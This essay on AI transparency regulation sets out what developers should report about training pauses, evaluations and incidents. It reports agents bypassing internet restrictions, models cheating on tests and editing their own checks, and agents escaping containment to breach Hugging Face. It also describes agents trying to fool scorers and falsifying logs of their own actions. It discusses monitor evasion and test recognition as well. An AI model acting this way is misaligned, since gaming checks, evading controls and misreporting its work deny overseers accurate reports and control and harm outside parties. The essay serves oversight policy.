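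Training stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's internet restrictions on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI explained that its safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second seems to have held, since a human reviewer acknowledged an alert. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

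This account is much more useful to a regulator than the one from August because it names OpenAI's assumptions. A reader can see which assumption failed, and that detecting a breach does not help if nobody stops the run. A regulator that had received the assumptions before training began could have asked how OpenAI had tested the first one.

The August post is also more useful in hindsight because it gave a specific time limit. OpenAI said that after a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and should otherwise pause the activity. If the September alert was of that kind, staff missed the target by about two hours. Readers could not have worked this out if OpenAI had promised only a "rapid response".

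OpenAI gave two versions of the condition for ending the September pause. In its report, the company said it would wait until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done further red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards. It also said it would never resume training the model involved. In the statement that Condon quotes, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A regulator could ask for proof that the gap is closed, but could not test whether OpenAI is confident.

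California's emergency office may have learned more from the confidential summaries than the public knows. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI also asks California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. This monitoring would create the records needed for a good account, but developers would still choose what to tell the public about a pause unless the law also required them to report it.

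### One disclosure, written twice

Suppose an invented developer has finished an RL run on a model that was already over the legal threshold. It planned to use 2.0 × 10²⁵ operations and used 2.1 × 10²⁵. A reader with only these figures would conclude that the run went almost exactly to plan. The developer's lawyers might add this account:

> We trained the model under rigorous safety protocols. During training we identified unexpected behaviors and paused the run as a precaution. We resumed after strengthening our safeguards. Our staff use the model internally under appropriate oversight.

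Every sentence could be true, and a regulator could do nothing with it except write back to ask what happened. The same developer could have written:

> We wanted the model to finish software tasks that take a person a full day. Compared with the last run, we raised the maximum session length from 8 hours to 24 and let the model install software. On March 12, ten days after the start, we found that the model had changed its own tests to get a pass in 140 of 6,000 sessions. In three of them it had also found a password on a test machine and used it to open the answers. In our safety case, we had assumed that these machines held no passwords. We paused for nine days and set two conditions for restarting. We had to find no passwords in a search of every machine, and the model had to cheat in fewer than 30 of 6,000 new sessions. We met the first condition but not the second, because the model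 cheated in 48 sessions. We restarted anyway, because all 48 cases were minor and we now end any session in which we detect cheating. One of our safety engineers disagreed, and we attach her reasons. Since March 25, about 60 engineers have used the model to write code and training data. A person reviews all the code but none of the data. Our monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and our main doubt is whether the model could cheat without writing anything down.

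A form could hold the dates and counts, but not the reason for restarting, the failed assumption or the doubt about the monitor. The regulator can act on each passage.

| What the developer disclosed | What a regulator could do |
|---|---|
| It tripled the length of sessions and let the model install software | Ask whether it had tested its safeguards with sessions of 24 hours |
| Its safety case had wrongly assumed that there were no passwords | Ask for a new safety case and the results of the search |
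| It restarted although the model cheated in 48 sessions and the limit was 30 | Read the engineer's objections and decide whether to investigate |
| Nobody reviews the training data that the model writes | Ask for a sample and have an expert check it |
| Its monitor relies on the model's written reasoning | Ask an outside evaluator to test whether the model can cheat unnoticed |

Few developers would volunteer that they had missed their own condition. If a developer could write the condition after seeing the result, it would set the limit at 50 sessions and report that it had passed. The pause notice prevents this by requiring the developer to file the limit of 30 before it runs the new sessions. The developer could still raise the limit later, but it would have to explain why to a regulator that already had the original limit.

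## What should a developer have to say about its evaluations?

A developer should have to explain how it got every score that affects a safety decision, because one model can get very different scores under different test conditions. The developer can report most of those conditions in a form, but it needs prose to explain why it stopped trying to raise the score, what went wrong during the test, and why the result justified releasing the model.

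### Three time horizons from one set of attempts

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. There were more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR summarizes such results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

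METR's estimate depended on how it treated cheating. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
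|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly four times, cheating three times and failing three times. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if cheating counts as success, and 57 percent (four out of seven) if the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 percent, so this task is too long for the model under METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, but not under the other two.

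All three ways of handling cheating can mislead. Counting it as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the confidence interval extended up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is also far longer than any task in the set, and METR considers it well outside the range it can measure reliably.

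METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would have put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer points out, and would not have known that METR based its conclusion on other evidence.

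### Two scores on the same day

A harness is the software, tools and instructions through which a tester runs a model. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, each from a different harness. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people.

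Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

Those two scores also came from different reasoning-effort settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 98.6 percent with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

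Neither score is wrong. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. A regulator would want the Standard score to compare two developers, but would learn more from the Provider Adapter score about what customers could do with Astra.

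A score reported without its harness can easily mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The older model's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7 percent. The like-for-like improvement was therefore about eightfold, not almost thirteenfold as the comparison suggested. TNW admits its own launch coverage made this mistake. OpenAI's launch announcement gave the 99.9 percent near the top without naming the harness there.

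OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness was unfair to its models. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the company turned on two settings it uses in its own products. The paper recommended that anyone comparing models use those settings.

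A developer benefits from a high score on a puzzle test, so it has a reason to look for settings that hold its model back. It has much less reason to look when the test is whether the model can help build a weapon, because it benefits from a low score. The law therefore needs to require developers to describe the harness most carefully for tests of dangerous abilities.

### Conditions that can change the conclusion

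A reader needs to know which version of the model the developer tested and which safeguards were active. Tests with safeguards show what an ordinary user could get the model to do, while tests without safeguards show what might happen if somebody bypassed them. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" had gone beyond its authorized target in 48 percent of trials in a new test, and that Astra had done so in none. OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether Astra also ran without those safeguards. If it did, the comparison shows that Astra behaves better, but if it didn't, the safeguards might account for some of the difference.

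The developer must also explain how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, with invented examples of good answers. In one example, a model's score rises from 47.3 percent under ordinary conditions to 63.7 percent when the testers add supporting software, relax the resource limits and use the best of five answers. A determined attacker could do all of these things, so a developer that reported only the lower score would understate the danger.

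Small changes in scoring can hide an improvement. OpenAI reported in spring 2025 that its o3 model and its older o1 model both scored 59 percent on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, when asked to pick one correct answer to each question. The test's designers recommend a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version may have been unable to register further progress. OpenAI reported its scores before the designers had published their recommendation. Still, a regulator that relied on the two equal scores would have concluded that the new model was no better at this work.

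Comparisons with people help readers judge what a model's score means. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biological and chemical scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison on the virology test is unreliable because the experts took a harder version.

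The developer also has to explain which people it compares the model with and how it measured their performance. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, while OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public ones. Both can be true, because a person can finish a game and still score badly by taking too many actions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set its baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it, which leaves out people who got stuck.

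A model may also recognize that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Good behavior in a test that the model recognizes may be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use. A developer should report how often it saw signs that the model recognized a test, how it looked for those signs, and whether the model behaved differently when they appeared.

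However, a lower count may be a bad sign. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might worry more if a future model showed far fewer such problems, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A table would show only that the count had fallen, so the developer has to explain why it thinks that happened.

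### Who ran the test, and who could publish

When outside testers take part, readers need to know what the testers could see and whether they were free to report it. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness, and answers to a questionnaire. METR used this access mainly to test what the model could do, and less to test how it tends to behave.

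OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and their review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had accepted the same condition when it evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

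METR volunteered this information, and a law should require it. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a tester that published no criticism found nothing wrong or could not get permission to publish. Some testers have more freedom. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, has published reports on its assessments independently of the developers and plans to continue when it thinks this would help.

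### From the result to the decision

A developer should explain what it would have done if the result had been different. Under STREAM, the developer states which scores would count as strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In one of the standard's invented examples, the developer decided in advance that a score below 60 percent would rule out expert-level troubleshooting. A score of 60 percent or more would be only minor evidence of that skill and would lead to further tests.

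A developer that commits in advance to how it will interpret scores cannot treat every result as reassuring. If the model scores 55 percent, the reader knows that the developer had agreed beforehand to treat that score as safe. If it scores 65 percent, the developer has to describe the further tests or admit that it did none.

The standard also covers what would prove the developer's overall conclusion wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement among staff. A regulator could act on each of these. For example, if staff disagreed about a result and had two days to interpret it, the regulator might ask for the raw records.

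### STREAM and the EU Model Report

STREAM's first version has 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Each criterion sets out the minimum a developer must report for partial credit and what it must add for full credit. The EU's Model Report covers the same topics more broadly, for every kind of systemic risk.

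| Subject | STREAM | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested; how their abilities differ from those of the released one | Comparison of scores across versions |
| Safeguards | Which were active; attempts to get round them | Comparison of the risk with safeguards and with the model's abilities fully drawn out |
| Drawing out abilities | Prompts, tools, supporting software and resource limits | Description of the method |
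| Scoring | Answer format, grading, quality checks, and agreement between graders | Description of the method |
| Examples | At least one question and answer | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs |
| Human comparison | Number of people, qualifications, recruitment and scores, or a reason for having none | Comparison of scores, where applicable |
| Recognition of the test | Not listed | Not listed |
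| Outside testers | Confirmation from a third party when the developer withholds sensitive details | Access and resources provided; reasons for choosing the testers, or for using none; their available reports |
| Main reader | Public | AI Office |

STREAM is more precise about what counts as an adequate answer. A developer could give the AI Office one vague sentence about how it drew out a model's abilities, and the office would have to ask for more. Under STREAM, the developer must at least list its prompting methods, tools and supporting software. For full credit, it must also give its limits on time or length.

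The European Commission's chapter has better rules on evidence and on outside testers. A developer choosing a single example for STREAM could pick a flattering one, although to get full credit it has to say whether the example is typical. The random samples required by the chapter are harder to manipulate. The chapter also requires developers to include outside testers' reports while letting the testers keep control over publishing their findings. This applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a contract like the one between OpenAI and METR could still limit what appears.

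The AI Office could adopt STREAM's minimum answers as its definition of an adequate description, and STREAM could require random samples, with dangerous details removed. Both should require developers to report signs that the model recognized the test. STREAM should also require developers to state who could block publication.

STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological tests with a fixed set of questions, not red-teaming or trials that measure how much a model helps people. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cyberattacks and AI research would be fairly easy. A version for tests in which a model uses software for hours would need a rule on cheating. The criteria already require developers to disclose unusual scoring choices that could meaningfully affect the result.

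In 2025, Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two researchers independently scored most of the tests, settled their disagreements with a third, and invited the companies to comment. Of the 23 criteria they compared, at least one report partly met each of 16, but none met the other seven. No report included an example question, a full account of how the developer had drawn out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

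These reports were among the most detailed of their time, but they predate STREAM, and later reports may be better. Developers could have filled some of the gaps by copying a few details from a test's original paper, so secrecy does not explain all of them. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, also recommends publishing one example question for each test, with hazardous details removed.

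### Five measures of whether anyone can monitor a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers and outside testers read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of cheating or harmful plans. If the text becomes harder to understand or less accurate, they lose one of their best ways of interpreting other tests. The EU chapter lists less legible reasoning as an example of a change developers should report to the AI Office.

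In November 2026, Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about chain-of-thought monitorability (*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). They chose five indicators from 21 candidates and marked each developer's disclosure on each indicator as full, partial or absent. All three developers received the same marks.

| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Mark for all three |
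|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | How well the text reflects the computation the model actually performed | Partial |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviors that the monitoring system misses in standard tests | Partial |
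| Uplift | How much better a monitor works when it can read the reasoning as well as see the model's actions | Full |

Developers with identical marks differ in how and where they report their results. Google DeepMind reports legibility as Davies and Bearman propose, while Anthropic and OpenAI use other definitions, yet all three are marked "partial". Google DeepMind also received the same mark as the others on faithfulness, although it has studied faithfulness mainly in separate research papers. A partial mark can mean that a developer tested only one kind of task, published the result outside its system card, or gave a summary without the raw data.

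Readers can't use the published figures to rank the companies either. On detection, OpenAI publishes average results under ordinary conditions and separate scores for tests designed to defeat the monitor. Anthropic uses several sets of such tests, and Google DeepMind includes one based on its own internal code. If one company's monitor missed 5 percent of harmful actions and another's missed 10 percent, the second monitor might still be better, because its test might have been harder. Even on uplift, where all three companies received full marks, they used different tasks, conditions and measures.

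Davies and Bearman did not prescribe which tests developers should use, because they wanted developers to be able to adopt better methods as they appear and thought that a fixed test would be easier to game. This is reasonable, but it leaves in place much of the variation that they say prevents comparison. They also argue that reporting all five indicators is feasible because each has been reported by at least one developer. For four of the five, however, no developer has reported fully, so their audit shows only that partial reporting of those four is feasible.

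Until the companies use the same test, the most useful comparison is between one developer's new and old models. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, and readers could learn from this without knowing how Anthropic measures the same thing. The comparison works only if the developer uses the same definition for both models. A rule could require any developer that changes a definition to retest its previous model under the new definition, much as companies restate last year's accounts when they change an accounting method.

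### What belongs in a form

An item belongs in a fixed field if the regulator can define the possible answers in advance and will want to compare them across models. It needs prose if it is a reason, a judgement or something nobody expected.

| Item | Fixed fields | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name and date; whether it is the released version; active safeguards | How any differences from the released version could affect the score |
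| Effort to draw out abilities | Time limits, attempts per task, tools, staff hours | Why the developer stopped there |
| Harness | Name and version; scores with a common harness and with the strongest one available | How the setup differs from what customers or attackers could use |
| Scoring | Number of tasks and exclusions; count of cheating attempts; score under each treatment | What counted as cheating; reasons for departing from the designer's method |
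| Human comparison | Number of people, qualifications, time allowed, score | Why the comparison is fair, or why there is none |
| Recognition of the test | Share of attempts with signs of it | How the developer looked for signs, and whether they weaken the result |
| Outside testers | Names, access, days of testing, who could block publication | The testers' own statement |
| Decision | Threshold, date the developer set it, result | Reasoning, other evidence, disagreements |

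An omission is easier to spot in a form with fields than in a paragraph, where most readers won't notice that a developer has left out an awkward condition. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that reports of tests on AI agents often omit the harness, the cost and the details needed to repeat the test. All of these would fit in fields.

But a regulator can create fields only for conditions it has thought of. A form designed before models cheated this often might have had no field for METR's three figures, so METR would have had to explain them in prose. Once a problem is familiar, the regulator can add a field for it. ARC Prize has done something similar with its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which now identifies the two harnesses its results can come from.

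A developer still needs to justify some choices after filling in every field of the form. The model of the invented developer from the start completed 62 of 200 simulated break-ins, or 31 percent, and the developer's safety framework calls for extra safeguards at 40 percent. Suppose the model cheated on 20 of the other tasks, and the developer counted those as failures. The form would show 31 percent with those tasks counted as failures, 34 percent with them discarded, and 41 percent with them counted as successes, which is over the threshold.

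Suppose also that the model had cheated by breaking into the computer that kept the scores, instead of the network it was supposed to attack. The developer would have good reason to count this as failure in a test of ordinary programming, but it looks much more like success in a test of whether the model can break into computers. The developer would have to defend its choice in prose, and a regulator with all three figures could reject the defense and apply the 40 percent rule.

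## What should a developer have to say about an incident?

A developer should have to report an incident in stages, because it must warn others before it can know the cause. The first notice can be short, but the final account should let an outside expert understand what happened, why the safeguards and staff didn't stop it, and what the developer has changed since. No current rule requires all of this. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, California did not require OpenAI to report it.

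### Definitions and deadlines

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
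- a model deceives its developer to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has come to harm.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026), which draws on nine cases of incident reporting in other industries, defines an incident much more broadly, as any event that caused real-world harm or could have, including near misses.

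The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by its consequences, such as a death or damage to property, and lawmakers wrote the definition with finished AI products in mind. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that a developer might therefore not have to report a cyberattack that did no physical damage. The European Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The Code of Practice has similar wording.

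The deadlines differ as much as the definitions. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out California's deadlines, and METR compares them with New York's.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First report** | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
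| **Contents** | Date; why the event qualifies; a short, plain statement; whether it involved internal use | A similar short statement | Nine items |
| **Later reports** | None required | None on a fixed schedule | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

The EU's deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer has less time to report a cyberattack than a death. An attack may still be spreading, and an early warning could help other companies defend themselves.

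### The EU's nine items

In November 2025 the European Commission published a template for serious incident reports. The Code of Practice lists what a report must cover, and each item requires a fixed entry, prose or both.

| Item | Form | What a useful answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Fixed | The date of discovery as well |
| Harm, and who suffered it | Both | Numbers and names in fields; the kind of harm in prose |
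| Chain of events | Prose | A time for each event |
| Model involved | Fixed | Version, and which safeguards were active |
| Evidence of the model's part in it | Prose | A list of the records the developer holds |
| What the developer has done or will do | Both | A date for each step, and the reason for it |
| What the authorities should do | Prose | Who else may be at risk |
| Root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed | Prose | The evidence for the suggested cause, and other possible causes |
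| Related patterns, such as data on near misses | Both | Counts in fields; what links the events in prose |

A developer that does not yet have some of this information must say so in the report. This is a good rule because it lets the regulator distinguish a question the developer cannot yet answer from one it forgot.

None of the nine items directly covers decisions by the developer's staff. At OpenAI, an employee saw a warning and let the test continue. The item on root causes concerns the model and its safeguards, so a developer could complete it without mentioning such a decision.

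### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Agents running on these models were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

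OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff had several chances to notice the danger earlier.

| Date (2026) | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes none |
| June 27 | An alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
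| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Rebuilt the service, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | Not detected at the time |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Not detected at the time |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
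| July 19–20 | An alert revealed attacks on OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and told the company |
| July 21 | | Told the public |

California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars. The provision on deception comes closest to applying, because the agents got round OpenAI's controls and tried to fool the software that scored them. But OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to fool people, and whether they showed "materially" greater catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener,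 the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities. If the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches applied and OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on July 20, its first report was due by July 25.

Federal law would not have filled the gap in California's law. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general duty to report a model's dangerous behavior before it does concrete harm. The SEC's rule on material cybersecurity incidents did not apply because OpenAI was a private company. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argued that the breach showed the United States needs better rules for sharing information about such incidents.

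### Two accounts of the same attack

On August 26, OpenAI published its 37-page report, and the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so the two accounts do not confirm each other.

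Only OpenAI could describe the missed warnings, its response and the training that led to the behavior. It found that the main model had increasingly probed the systems around it during one of its training runs, and was sometimes rewarded for it. The test also contained tasks that may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

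Wijk and colleagues reported the scale of the incident, which OpenAI's report omits. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The research model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI disclosed that this model "primarily" drove the attack, but not that hundreds of agents had cooperated.

The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to the test, as Fortune (2026) also reported in July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to know how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the piece of data that proved a task complete, but they had read a paper about the test and expected a scorer to check how they had obtained it. They looked for details of the scorer so that they could fool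 it. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data.

The difference affects what OpenAI needs to fix. If the agents were looking for answers, restricting access to the answers would help. If they were trying to deceive a scorer, OpenAI also has to find out how its models learned to do that and whether they would try the same thing on its other checks.

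The disagreement about the records is more worrying. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 records, about 7 percent of those they reviewed, in which an agent falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the cases they found were small trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read different logs from the ones it gave the investigators. A regulator should ask which logs the monitors read, because OpenAI's plan to prevent another breach depends heavily on monitoring.

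Nobody has explained why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but they don't know what it was. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on a scope that covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records the investigators reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The scope did not include the safeguards, OpenAI's response, how the behavior arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's account of why it missed the warnings is therefore unconfirmed.

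The investigators' best contribution to future reports may be their check on how much of the activity they had seen. OpenAI first gave them records of about 285 agents, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those to an agent in their records. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the investigators had about 30 percent of the activity. It then gave them a larger set of records, which brought the share to a little over 90 percent. A final report should include an estimate of this share, since a developer can accurately describe the records it examined and still miss most of an incident.

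Wijk and colleagues also disclosed a weakness in their method. The records were too long for people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze most of them. The model made errors, often favored the agent whose record it was reading, and could have misled the researchers without their noticing.

### Should developers have to report near misses?

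On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service. This was a near miss, because OpenAI knew of no harm to anyone else. GovAI wants developers to report near misses, including those that happen during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes requiring independent investigation of serious cases, specifying which records developers must keep, and making it easier to identify whose agent is responsible for an action.

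The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published two months before the breach, would leave near misses and other lesser events to voluntary channels. It argues that a broad duty to report would overwhelm regulators with reports, and that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar proposal that would require reports of events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Under that proposal, reporting even the completed attack on Hugging Face might have been voluntary.

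The Forum is right that some behavior is too common to report. OpenAI's review covered millions of model runs, and most of the cheating it found was looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of files. A regulator could do nothing useful with a separate report on each case. But a law could cover only cases in which a model gets past a barrier meant to contain it or uses an outside system without permission. OpenAI's staff noticed at most four such events between late May and July 19. Four reports in two months would be manageable, though the number would grow as monitoring improved.

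The case for voluntary channels is weaker. OpenAI belongs to the Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. When OpenAI found a flaw in the software behind its internal service, it told the supplier the next day, so voluntary reporting worked well for a familiar kind of problem. The message board was unfamiliar, and OpenAI says the leaders who handle incidents did not then know that it existed or why it mattered. A company can't volunteer a warning that its managers have not recognized, but it can follow a rule that requires a report whenever a model takes control of a system it was not supposed to control.

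A report might still not have prevented the attack. With a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have filed on July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and few regulators would have acted that quickly. The main benefit would probably have come from writing the report, because someone at OpenAI would have had to look for a connection between the events of May, June and July.

The attack on Hugging Face supports GovAI's call for better attribution. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. They found out three days later, when they compared stolen credentials. If the agents' traffic had been marked as OpenAI's, Hugging Face could have alerted OpenAI during the attack.

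The case also supports a duty to preserve records. OpenAI says it kept the compromised service's storage when it took the service offline on July 5. But it told the investigators that switching to a new version had erased the messages on the old board, and the investigators saw no message board activity from the ten days before the switch. A regulator would want to know whether the preserved storage still contains those messages. The later messages are not entirely reliable evidence either, because OpenAI copied them on July 20, a day after agents had regained administrator access and might have been able to change them.

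The argument for independent investigation is even stronger, because outsiders gave a different account of the motive and found tampering that OpenAI had not reported. However, OpenAI had invited them and could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their wording and redactions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not face the same pressure.

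*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a government agency investigate incidents. The agency could demand documents and access to the AI system, then require every relevant developer to make the improvements that the investigation showed were necessary. GovAI is concerned that the EU's rules do not require developers to share what they learn from incidents with each other.

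The two sides are closer on penalties. GovAI suggests a pilot "safe harbor", giving developers some legal protection when they report early and candidly. This would address much of the Forum's concern about discouraging companies from speaking up, while still requiring them to report.

### A drafting rule from nuclear power

The Forum recommends learning from nuclear energy, where operators must report some near misses. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.73, the operator of a nuclear plant must submit a written report within 60 days of discovering certain events, including events that could have prevented a safety system from doing its job, even if nothing went wrong. The duty applies whatever the plant was doing at the time, even if the reactor was shut down. An equivalent rule for AI would apply whether a model was in training, under test or on sale.

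The rule also sets a standard for the writing. Readers who know how commercial nuclear plants are designed, but not the details of this one, must be able to "understand the complete event". To meet it, the operator must cover:

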